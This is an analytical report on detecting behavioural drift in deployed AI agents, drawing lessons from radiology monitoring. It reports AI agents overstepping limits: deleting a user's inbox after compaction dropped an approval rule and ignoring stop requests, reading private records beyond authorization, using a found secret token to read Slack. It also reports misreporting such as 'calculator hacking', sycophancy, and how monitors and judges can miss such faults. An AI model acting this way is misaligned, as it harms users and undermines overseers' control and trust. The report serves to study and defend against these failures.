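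Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-April many developers were saying that Claude ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complicated work. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and reported that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in this analysis, but the symptoms match closely. Anthropic says that users' reports ultimately allowed it to find and fix the faults.

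The company also says that the changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through its API. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 through the API could have found no change throughout March and April, while people using the same weights in Claude Code were getting worse results.

### Tools and the way people use them

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had been getting worse since a new model arrived on September 15. OpenAI's usage figures showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a team to investigate full-time. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault. It found several small ones and some gradual changes in how people were using the product:

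- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it.
- A bug in how the software chose words made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- When the tool for editing files failed, the model sometimes deleted a file and created it again. That was risky if something interrupted it halfway.
- More sessions were using compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.
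- Users were connecting more outside tools to the agent, which made their setups more complicated.

The last two items can occur without any fault. OpenAI had introduced compaction as a feature, and users chose their own tools. An unchanged model could therefore seem to get worse over several weeks because people were using it in longer sessions and more complicated setups. Population shift can mislead a hospital in a similar way, since the inputs change while the model does not.

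OpenAI also reran its tests on earlier versions of the program and two months of changes to the model's instructions, and ruled these out as causes. But the investigation may have missed a fault that a user, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. By this account, a security measure that ran each time Codex started had been causing trouble since the October 1 release. The user reported the cause, with benchmarks, on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. If the account is right, the fault lasted more than three months, including the weeks when OpenAI's engineers were looking for this kind of problem.

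Users' requests can also change. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. The same flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone choosing a title for a poem. The risk of harm can therefore grow even if the model answers every question exactly as before.

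### Memory built up in use

Many agents keep notes between sessions, so two copies with the same weights and instructions can come to behave differently. The evidence for this comes mostly from controlled tests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a failure called authority collapse, in which the software that periodically condenses an agent's memories keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the agent may use it. An unverified remark from someone's email might later read like an established fact or an instruction. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing each memory with a label showing how much authority its source had eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

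Old memories can also become wrong. The review cites tests in which facts changed over time but the memory system only added entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, agents with this kind of memory did worse than agents with no memory. Accuracy held up if the system withdrew entries that newer ones contradicted.

OpenAI says that a user's stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. This is much weaker evidence than its account of the new weights. Memory faults are also hard for developers to investigate, because each user's memory is different and often private.

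### Instructions lost within a session

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the software usually has a model summarize the work so far, deletes the original history and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent can no longer access it unless it is also stored elsewhere.

This happened to Summer Yue, an AI researcher, in February 2026. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing without approval. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox too small to fill its context window. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait for approval, as Yue explained in a post quoted by Willison. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent then deleted the whole inbox and ignored messages telling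 it to stop until Yue ran to the computer to intervene.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until the user said so. After a compaction at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they sent a message such as "continue" that gave no such permission. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted emails in none before compaction and in 30 afterwards.

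The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%), so losing the instruction made deletion much more likely. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because some summaries had already redescribed the task as deleting emails.

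In a larger test, the researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations, and on average 17% survived. The result depended heavily on the material, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% of the instructions in one setting and 6.7% in another. The hardest setting was somewhat artificial, since each history joined about 128 unrelated chats, and an instruction from the first chat might reasonably count as out of date when the history is summarised. Even so, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 real instructions that people had written in software projects.

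Most of the models in that study were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on tasks that run for hours. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access and no building on the original's code. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

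Little of this showed in the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about the same whether compaction happened often or rarely. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its own files, while the rules existed only in the opening message. In real sessions between users and programming agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

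The experiment with the three rules covered only two programs, and a language model judged which rules were missing. The inbox experiment also showed that a missing rule is not the same as a broken one. Still, a developer who judged agents by completed tasks would have had no reason to suspect that the rules were disappearing.

Information can also vanish at steps other than compaction. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that software can drop or misdirect information between any two stages of an agent's work while every stage reports success. Routing faults similarly kept scans from reaching imaging models, but a hospital could count the missing scores. An agent that has lost an instruction still produces an answer, so counting missing outputs would not reveal the loss.

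### Agents that exceed their authorization

An agent may exceed its authorization even while its instructions are still in its context. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, using 648 simulated tasks and 13 models. They define authorization by the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The contact record already supplied is enough, but the agent, without being attacked or tricked, also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

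Every task had a permitted route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that was forbidden. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authorization | Completed the task without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
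| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped their limits most often. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped, partly because it completed few tasks. Overstepping was usually unnecessary, since at least one run had succeeded within the limits on 86% of the tasks analysed.

These rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and they built it by revising tasks until an agent took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. When a person checked 20 of the finished tasks, the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them.

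"Drift" may also be misleading here, because the study measured how often agents crossed a limit, not whether they did so more over time. The rates were steady when the researchers repeated the runs. The most common violation, reading data they did not need, happened mostly between a fifth and a half of the way through a task, so the agents did not simply become less careful as they worked. Extending the task or continuing for too long happened later, mostly after the halfway point.

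The figures suggest how overstepping could change between versions without anyone noticing. If a company replaced Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, perhaps because the newer model is much smaller and cheaper to run, task completion would stay at about 92%. But the share of these tasks on which the agent exceeded its authorization would rise from 43% to 61%.

The software around a model also affects how an agent behaves. When Cao and colleagues ran the newer Qwen model, with the same weights, in a program that plans all the steps before carrying them out, it overstepped its limits in only 8% of runs. But among the runs that stayed within them, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. A customer who tracked only the violation rate could have mistaken a less capable agent for a safer one.

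### Slow drift or sudden steps?

The most dramatic figures for gradual decline come from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). Rath modelled 847 workflows, some representing up to 18 months of use, and did not follow any deployed agents. The success rate of the simulated groups of agents fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and drift was detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These results depend on the assumptions in the model.

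Part of the result is also circular. Rath's stability index combines 12 measures, including how often people have to step in. The paper then reports that people had to step in about three times as often for systems with low scores on this index as for those with high scores. The 12 measures may still be useful as a list of things to watch, but the paper provides no evidence of whether real agents drift, or how quickly.

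The developers' accounts mostly describe sudden changes. An engineer changed something on a known date, behaviour changed with it, and the old behaviour returned when the company reversed the change. In this respect, these cases resemble the mammography software update in Grampian. The known faults lasted from four days to about six weeks, or more than three months if the user's account of Codex is right.

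Several sudden changes can look like a slow decline to users. The routing fault at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests at first and became much more common 24 days later. The three changes to Claude Code were introduced over six weeks. A user who felt that the agent had been getting worse since March would have been right, but a developer looking for one gradual cause would not have found it.

The best evidence of gradual change is OpenAI's finding that Codex users were relying more on compaction and connecting more tools. The finding concerns how people used the agent and covers weeks, not years, and OpenAI published no figures for either trend. Its tests link more compaction to worse results, but they don't show how much of the decline users reported came from compaction.

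Fixed weights do not degrade, so slow drift in an agent has to come from something else, such as growing memories, changing requests or many small updates. All of these occur in practice, so slow drift is plausible. But the published record is biased towards sudden changes, because they are easier to find. An engineer can search recent releases for the cause of a jump in complaints, as Anthropic eventually did. If the rate at which an agent overstepped rose by half a percentage point a month, no single release would stand out, and users might get used to it.

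## Which of radiology's methods work on agents?

If users get used to an agent that slowly gets worse, only regular measurement will reveal the decline. Most of radiology's methods have a counterpart for language models, but researchers have tested some much more than others. In the table, "demonstrated" means experiments on language models show the method working. "Plausible" means the reasoning carries over but direct evidence is thin. "Unsupported" means good evidence is missing or the method's assumptions fail.

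| Method in radiology | Counterpart for agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a fixed test object | Rerunning fixed prompts or tasks on a schedule | Demonstrated for short answers, plausible for long tasks |
| Two-sample tests | Testing whether a service still runs the same model | Demonstrated |
| Checking image headers | Logging every change to the model, instructions and tools | Demonstrated for explaining some changes, not for detecting them |
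| Silent running | Replaying real requests through a new version | Plausible |
| A panel of other models | Models that judge the agent's work | Plausible |
| Monitoring internal representations | Persona vectors | Plausible for anyone who has the weights |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs | Tools that read only the conversation | Unsupported so far |
| Harmonization and score alignment | Adjusting instructions until the old behaviour returns | Unsupported |

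### Fixed prompts on a schedule

Sending a model the same prompts every day is like scanning the same phantom, or test object, every month. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) describe about 100 short tests, some with images, that they run daily on models from seven developers. Each test has one exact answer, so nobody has to judge the replies. A complete run costs less than $50, whereas one comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000. Few people could afford to repeat a comparison that expensive often enough to detect drift.

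In a trial from July 20 to 28, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days. On July 29, OpenAI reported on X that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with that change causing the apparent decline, but Cummins-Mburu and colleagues say only that performance may have worsened. During two weeks in August, scores varied so much from day to day that the three best models often swapped ranks.

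Chance can cause some of this variation. If a model gets 80 of 100 tests right on average, its daily score can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, so a 5-point fall on one day could easily be chance. Averaging 14 days cuts the standard deviation to about 1 point, so a 5-point fall in a two-week average would be hard to explain by chance. A control chart could detect smaller falls by adding them up over time.

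A model's performance can also vary with the time of day. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), Tschisgale and Wulff gave a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no trend over the three months. But daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the series, and the cycles' highest and lowest points differed by 0.14. The researchers suspect busy servers are the cause.

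This result comes from one model on one problem, so the size of the cycles may differ for other models and problems. Still, a tester who compared results from a Monday morning with results from a Saturday night could mistake a cycle for drift. Testing at the same hour every day reduces this risk, but it could miss faults that occur only when the servers are busy.

All of these experiments used short questions, so extending their results to agents is an inference. Tests through the API would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, so scheduled tasks would have to run in the product customers use. They should include interrupted sessions and sessions long enough for the software to summarize the history. The inbox experiment, in which agents deleted emails after losing the instruction to wait, would be a good test of this kind, though much more expensive than a short question.

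Phantoms have one advantage over prompts because a scanner can't learn what a phantom should look like. If published test questions end up in a later model's training data, that model's scores can rise without real improvement. A company that tests its agents this way should keep some of its test tasks private.

### Is it still the same model?

A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't inspect its weights and has to compare its answers instead. Models normally generate text partly at random, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. The customer needs a two-sample test on many answers.

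Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD in *Model Equality Testing*, the same test that other researchers ran on chest X-rays. They measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers match. For example, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match in three of four positions. This measure is crude, because an extra word at the beginning would shift all the others and leave no matches, but it needed fewer answers to detect a difference than the alternatives they tried.

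In simulations, the researchers compared original models with altered versions, some with weights stored less precisely to save money and others with a hidden statistical watermark added to their text. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it detected swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about 75% of the time.

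Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, and all of its services passed. The team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.) These differences were between services, like those between makes of mammography machine. A customer can use the same test to look for drift in one service by using that service's earlier answers as the reference set.

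The size of a difference only roughly predicted harm. On programming tasks, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. As with the chest X-ray models, a large shift is a reason to check performance but can't replace the check.

A cheaper test uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words before it picks one. Some services return the highest of these on request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the servers process different requests together, so the researchers average the values over several requests and test whether the averages have changed.

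The table compares three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking output probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

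Model equality testing probably looks weak here because many of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of further training. Few customers would care about such small changes, but the low cost matters to anyone who wants to test hourly. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the causes of those changes remain unknown.

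The tracker detected no change in the dated version of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff were testing in the same months. Both results can be right, because the tracker compared each 24 hours with the previous 24, which averages out a daily cycle. Because its baseline kept moving, it could also miss slow drift, like a recall chart that uses the last three months as its baseline.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its baseline fixed until an alarm goes off. Every few hours, the system collects 800 very short answers, compares them with the baseline and adds the result to the evidence from earlier rounds. In controlled tests, it detected a different model, a new version, new serving software and less precise weights in the first round after each change. A small cut in temperature, which controls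 how randomly a model picks its words, took 18 rounds to detect. A test without a fixed baseline might never have accumulated enough evidence to detect it.

The system also worked on commercial services. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. At another company, DeepInfra, nearly every round in November 2025 set off an alarm, so a customer could not have told a new fault from the usual instability.

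Tracking probabilities often isn't possible, because only 23% of the services that responded to the researchers returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the words a model produces. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely word. If a prompt sometimes produces "yes" and sometimes "no" at that setting, the two words must be almost exactly tied in probability. Even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

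If the two words are equally likely, three requests with the same prompt will all return the same word in a quarter of checks. Five such prompts will all do this only about once in 1,000 checks, so 15 very short requests can be enough to reveal that the ties have gone. In the researchers' experiments, this approach reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier method that used only words reached 0.88 for $67 a year. They found suitable prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 services they searched.

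Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and found that some gave answers that differed from the official model's. It also cautions that a pass covers only the tested prompts and doesn't certify that the reseller supplies the right model.

These methods can reliably detect many changes in a model or its servers, and almost any customer could afford them. But a one-word reply can't show whether an agent now deletes files without permission. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their probability test as a first check that triggers a closer investigation.

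### Logs of changes

Image headers helped explain the jump in recalls in Grampian. The equivalent for an agent is a dated log of every change to its model, instructions, tools, memory and settings.

There is some direct evidence that such logs help. Chauvin and colleagues used prompts with tied words to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog explained one. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters. Another entry in the same changelog may explain two more changes, although those occurred at other companies. The remaining five have no known explanation.

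Customers can log their own instructions, tools and program versions, but they depend on the provider for records of everything else. The provider may not know about every change either, because an employee who makes one without permission is unlikely to log it. In three incidents in 2025, someone altered the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

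Even an accurate changelog entry doesn't reveal what a change will do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had announced two of its changes to Claude Code in the public changelog, but users still had to discover the effects themselves. Entries describe what engineers intended, so an honest entry for the change that deleted old reasoning would not have mentioned the bug in it.

A log is therefore most useful after an alarm, when it narrows the search to a few dates. A customer can also use it to decide when to run extra tests.

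### Replaying real requests

A developer could imitate the silent running of Google's mammography model in London by saving real requests, with the users' permission, and running them through a new version before release. Because both versions would receive the same requests, a change in what users ask for could not explain any difference between them.

Replaying recorded tasks on a new version is simple for single answers but harder for agents, because each action affects what happens next. If the old version opened a file and the new one searches the web instead, the recording contains no search results to give it. If the new version has a 5% chance of departing from the recorded path at each step, only about 36% of 20-step tasks will still be on that path at the end.

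One solution is to rebuild the customer's files and tools in an isolated copy, where the new version can act without doing damage. This takes a lot of work, and the copy may leave out whatever caused problems in the real system. A simpler option is to give the new version the recorded history up to a certain step and compare only its next action. This could show that the new version is more likely to delete a file, but not that it stops following an instruction 50 steps later.

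Replay also works only if someone measures the right behaviour. Replaying a million conversations through the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release would not have helped unless someone had checked the answers for flattery. Privacy limits the method too, as Anthropic found when it investigated its server faults in 2025.

After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised to test every change to the program's instructions more broadly, and to use waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable. A gradual rollout resembles silent running because the company can compare the old and new versions at the same time, but some customers receive the new version's work, whereas no woman in London received a result from the model. The case for replay therefore rests mainly on its logic and on experience in radiology.

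### Models as judges

A second language model can read the record of an agent's actions and check whether the agent stayed within its instructions, much as five networks checked a bleed detector at Stanford. This method can cover far more records than human review, and it works without a labelled answer for each task.

But the judge can also change. While investigating the bug that deleted old reasoning, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code again. With all the relevant code available, the reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is a single case, but it suggests that an upgraded judge could find more faults even if the agent had not changed. The language models that label radiology reports have the same problem.

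As a precaution, the company can keep the judge's version fixed and regularly rerun it on records that people have labelled. When the company has to replace the judge, it can run both versions on the same records for a while and measure the difference. The judge's behaviour can change even if its version name doesn't, so the company should also run the tests for a changed model on the judge.

Shared mistakes are harder to remove. The Stanford networks sometimes all agreed with the detector when it was wrong, and a judge built on the same model as the agent might accept the agent's reasons for exceeding its authorization. A judge from another developer could reduce this risk but would not eliminate it, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

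### Looking inside the model, or only at the conversation

Persona vectors are the closest counterpart to monitoring an imaging model's internal representations. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes the method, which comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. They looked for directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A direction assigns a weight to each internal number, and the trait's score is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. For example, if two internal numbers are 3 and 1 and their weights are 0.5 and 1, the score is 2.5, and it rises to 3.5 if the first number rises to 5.

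Wang reports that Chen and colleagues could use such scores to monitor and steer a trait while a model was in use, and to predict how further training would shift it. A developer could track the average score from week to week. It is still an inference that this would work for drift across versions, because new weights can change what the internal numbers mean. The developer would have to find the direction again in each version and check that the old and new scores were comparable. The method also covers only traits that someone has thought to look for, and customers of closed models can't use it.

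Wang built Nautilus Compass for those customers. The user writes short sentences that describe good habits and known mistakes. The software converts these sentences and each new user message into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the message is to each sentence. It subtracts the average similarity for the three closest mistakes from the average for the three closest good habits. If the averages are 0.48 for the good habits and 0.53 for the mistakes, the result is −0.05. That is below the limit of −0.032, so the software adds a warning to the agent's context.

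Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on messages from real Claude Code sessions, labeled by a judge model. In an earlier test on invented messages, sentences worded as general maxims gave an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 0.79.

The larger problem is that the score depends on what the user writes, not on what the agent does. If a new version of the model began ignoring instructions, the score would stay the same until users changed their messages, perhaps to complain. The score is more like a monitor of which patients come to the hospital. It may help predict when an agent is likely to go wrong, but the AUC is not evidence that it can detect behavioural drift. Wang also tested the warnings on six other models, where they significantly reduced fabrication but had no significant effect on the other three behaviours measured, including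 refusal to carry out destructive actions.

Hafez and colleagues use both sides of the conversation. Their main measure is the share of uncertainty about the next message that the current message removes when the previous message is already known. This share fell by 87% to 92% when they replaced messages with others from the same conversation. But the conversations contained no known faults, and the researchers have not tested an alarm threshold or measured a false alarm rate or detection delay. All 58 conversations between a person and a model came from one author.

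### Why harmonization and score alignment transfer badly

Harmonization and score alignment need a number to adjust. ComBat corrects a measurement such as a brain volume, and Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA) corrects a model's score. An agent produces a series of actions, and no formula can convert an action such as deleting a file into the one the previous version would have taken.

For agents, the nearest equivalent to UPA is rewriting the instructions until the new version behaves like the old one. Anthropic did something like this when it instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to keep its text short, because the model wrote longer answers than its predecessor. The correction made the agent's code worse. UPA can't do that kind of damage because it changes the scores without changing their order.

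Matching an old rate can also hide a real change. Suppose an agent refuses more requests than it did last year because more people are asking for help with crimes. If the developer adjusts it to refuse at last year's rate, it will help some of those people. Similarly, if more patients had pneumonia one winter, UPA would lower the rate of positive predictions to match the old one and miss some cases.

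Alignment could still be useful for the judge. Suppose a judge model scores every task for suspicious behaviour and people review the tasks above a threshold. After an update to the judge, UPA could convert its new scores to the old scale. However, aligning the scores on recent tasks would hide any real rise in bad behaviour during the same weeks. Having both versions of the judge score the same old tasks would be safer, just as scanning the same volunteers on different scanners separates the effect of the scanner from that of disease. This approach is an inference from imaging and requires only stored records.

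### The cost of watching a rare act

The acts that matter most may be rare. Suppose an agent deletes something without permission in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and after an update it does so in 2. To compare the two periods, the number of tasks needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 23,500 independent tasks, yet the comparison depends on only about 24 deletions in the first period and 47 in the second.

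| Change in the rate | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
| From 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| From 1 to 5 per 1,000 | 2,900 |
| From 43% to 61% | 117 |

A company that gives its agent 200 tasks a day would need almost four months to collect the 23,500 tasks for each period. A developer whose agent handles a million tasks a day would need 34 minutes, if every task were checked. If a long record had already established the old rate, about 10,000 new tasks would be enough. At 50 cents to run and check each test task, the two periods together would cost $23,500, whereas tracking output probabilities costs 14 cents a year and can show that a model has changed.

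The calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but failures can cluster among a few users, as they did with Anthropic's routing fault. If tasks come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 45,000 in each period.

A judge's errors add to the problem. Suppose a judge catches every unauthorized deletion but also wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks. It would flag about 11 of every 1,000 tasks before the update and 12 afterwards. Detecting that difference from the flags alone would take nearly 180,000 tasks in each period. If the judge's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, flags would increase by the same amount even if the agent had not changed. Having people read the flagged records would solve both problems. With 23,500 tasks in each period, they would need to read about 540 of the 47,000 records.

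Small tests before release offer little reassurance about acts such as unauthorized deletions. If an agent completes 500 tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per 1,000 tasks, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

Stress tests need fewer tasks because agents exceed their authorization more often in them. About 117 tasks for each model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Cao and colleagues' two Qwen models, which exceeded their authorization in 43% and 61% of tasks. A company could run that many after every update or whenever a cheaper test showed that the model had changed. But nobody has shown that a rise on a stress test predicts a similar rise in ordinary work, and some agents may behave differently when they recognize a test. A company could use stress tests to decide when to investigate, but it would still need records of real tasks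 to learn how often its agent exceeds its authorization.

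## Where does the comparison between scanners and agents fail?

Counting how often an agent exceeds its authorization reveals drift only if this year's tasks resemble last year's and people still agree on what to count. Both are usually safe assumptions in imaging. Imaging monitors also depend on the model giving each case a single score, the measurement not changing what it measures, and the model staying the same while its inputs change. None of these conditions fully holds for agents, though some gaps are easier to work around than others.

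### Users bring new tasks

The group of women who attend breast screening changes slowly from year to year, but the work people give to agents can change within months, partly because they give harder tasks to better agents.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used a language model to estimate how long each request to OpenAI's Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The number of active users also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who were not software developers.

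Some of this increase could come from people sending more requests, since each request is another chance to send a long one. But if all users were alike, they would have to send about 14 times as many requests to explain the eight-hour figures, and less than three times as many to explain the one-hour figures. Because these multiples differ so much, the tasks had probably become longer too.

What people use chat for also changes. In its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November and February, partly because of winter holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) shows shorter cycles, with personal use rising from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline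 as on an average day in May.

The best reply is to measure the agent separately on fixed types of task. In this invented example, an agent gets better at staying within its instructions on both short and long tasks, but users give it more long ones.

| | Oversteps on short tasks | Oversteps on long tasks | Share of tasks that are long | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
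| This year | 1.5% | 8% | 40% | 4.1% |

The overall rate rises by almost half even though the agent has improved. Applying this year's rates to last year's mix of tasks gives 2.15%, which shows the improvement.

Anthropic's data suggest such comparisons are feasible. Almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in an earlier one. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was only about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task.

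Fixed task types have limits. Johnston and colleagues note that a single category of programming request can cover both a one-line change and a complete application, so tasks can get harder without changing type. A new type has no history to compare with. Splitting the data by type also leaves fewer tasks in each group, which makes changes in rare faults even harder to detect.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much changing requests matter. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by having it answer requests that people had sent to GPT-5.2. Their worst prediction was wrong by a factor of 21, but the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A monitor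 would still report a 2.5-fold rise in a rate as serious drift.

### One score can't cover every fault

Mia, the mammography model in Grampian, gave each screening exam a single score. An agent's run can include hundreds of actions, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. A user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked through a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. Checking settings is a normal part of debugging, but the model was wrong to use the token without permission. A monitor could recognize this only by comparing the model's actions with the user's request.

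A second model can still summarize an agent's run as one number. OpenAI's monitor rates the severity of each run from 0 to 4, where level 3 includes acts such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI ran two models on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is close to an operating point in imaging and is useful for the same reason. But the total doesn't show changes in the kinds of fault. Flags for credential searches became more frequent with GPT-6 Astra, even though serious flags overall fell by half. A company with valuable passwords on its systems might care more about that increase than the total.

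Tracking each kind of fault separately would reveal this, but it would also cause more false alarms. OpenAI has expanded its list from 6 categories to 11. If a developer tested 11 independent categories, each with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm in 43% of rounds.

A list also can't include a fault that nobody has seen. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The labels in the Mississauga chest X-ray study similarly didn't cover COVID-19.

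Developers can have a model look for anything suspicious in a sample of conversations, not only for the faults they have listed. Williams and colleagues report that such an audit would have found calculator hacking before release. They ran the audit after the fact and on one fairly common fault, so their result is weak evidence that an audit would find a rare one.

### People disagree about the right answer

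A biopsy or several years of follow-up can usually show whether a woman had breast cancer, but no later test shows whether an agent's answer was too flattering.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people read each of 300 answers and judged whether it suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. On average, they agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. If every judgement was yes or no, one of the three disagreed with the other two on about 37% of the answers.

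In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people used written rules to judge 48 exchanges. They agreed on 86.1% of the final verdicts, or 0.67 out of 1 after correcting for chance. Agreement was lower, at 0.46, on whether the user had given the model a cue to agree with. The raters in both studies included the researchers, who knew the definitions well, so outsiders might agree even less.

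Overreach is sometimes clear, as when a user tells an agent not to delete emails and it deletes them. But many cases are borderline. In OpenAI's tests of whether a model had permission to act, two models assessing the same work sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed the user's confirmation. Another case depended on whether saving a draft counted as uploading it.

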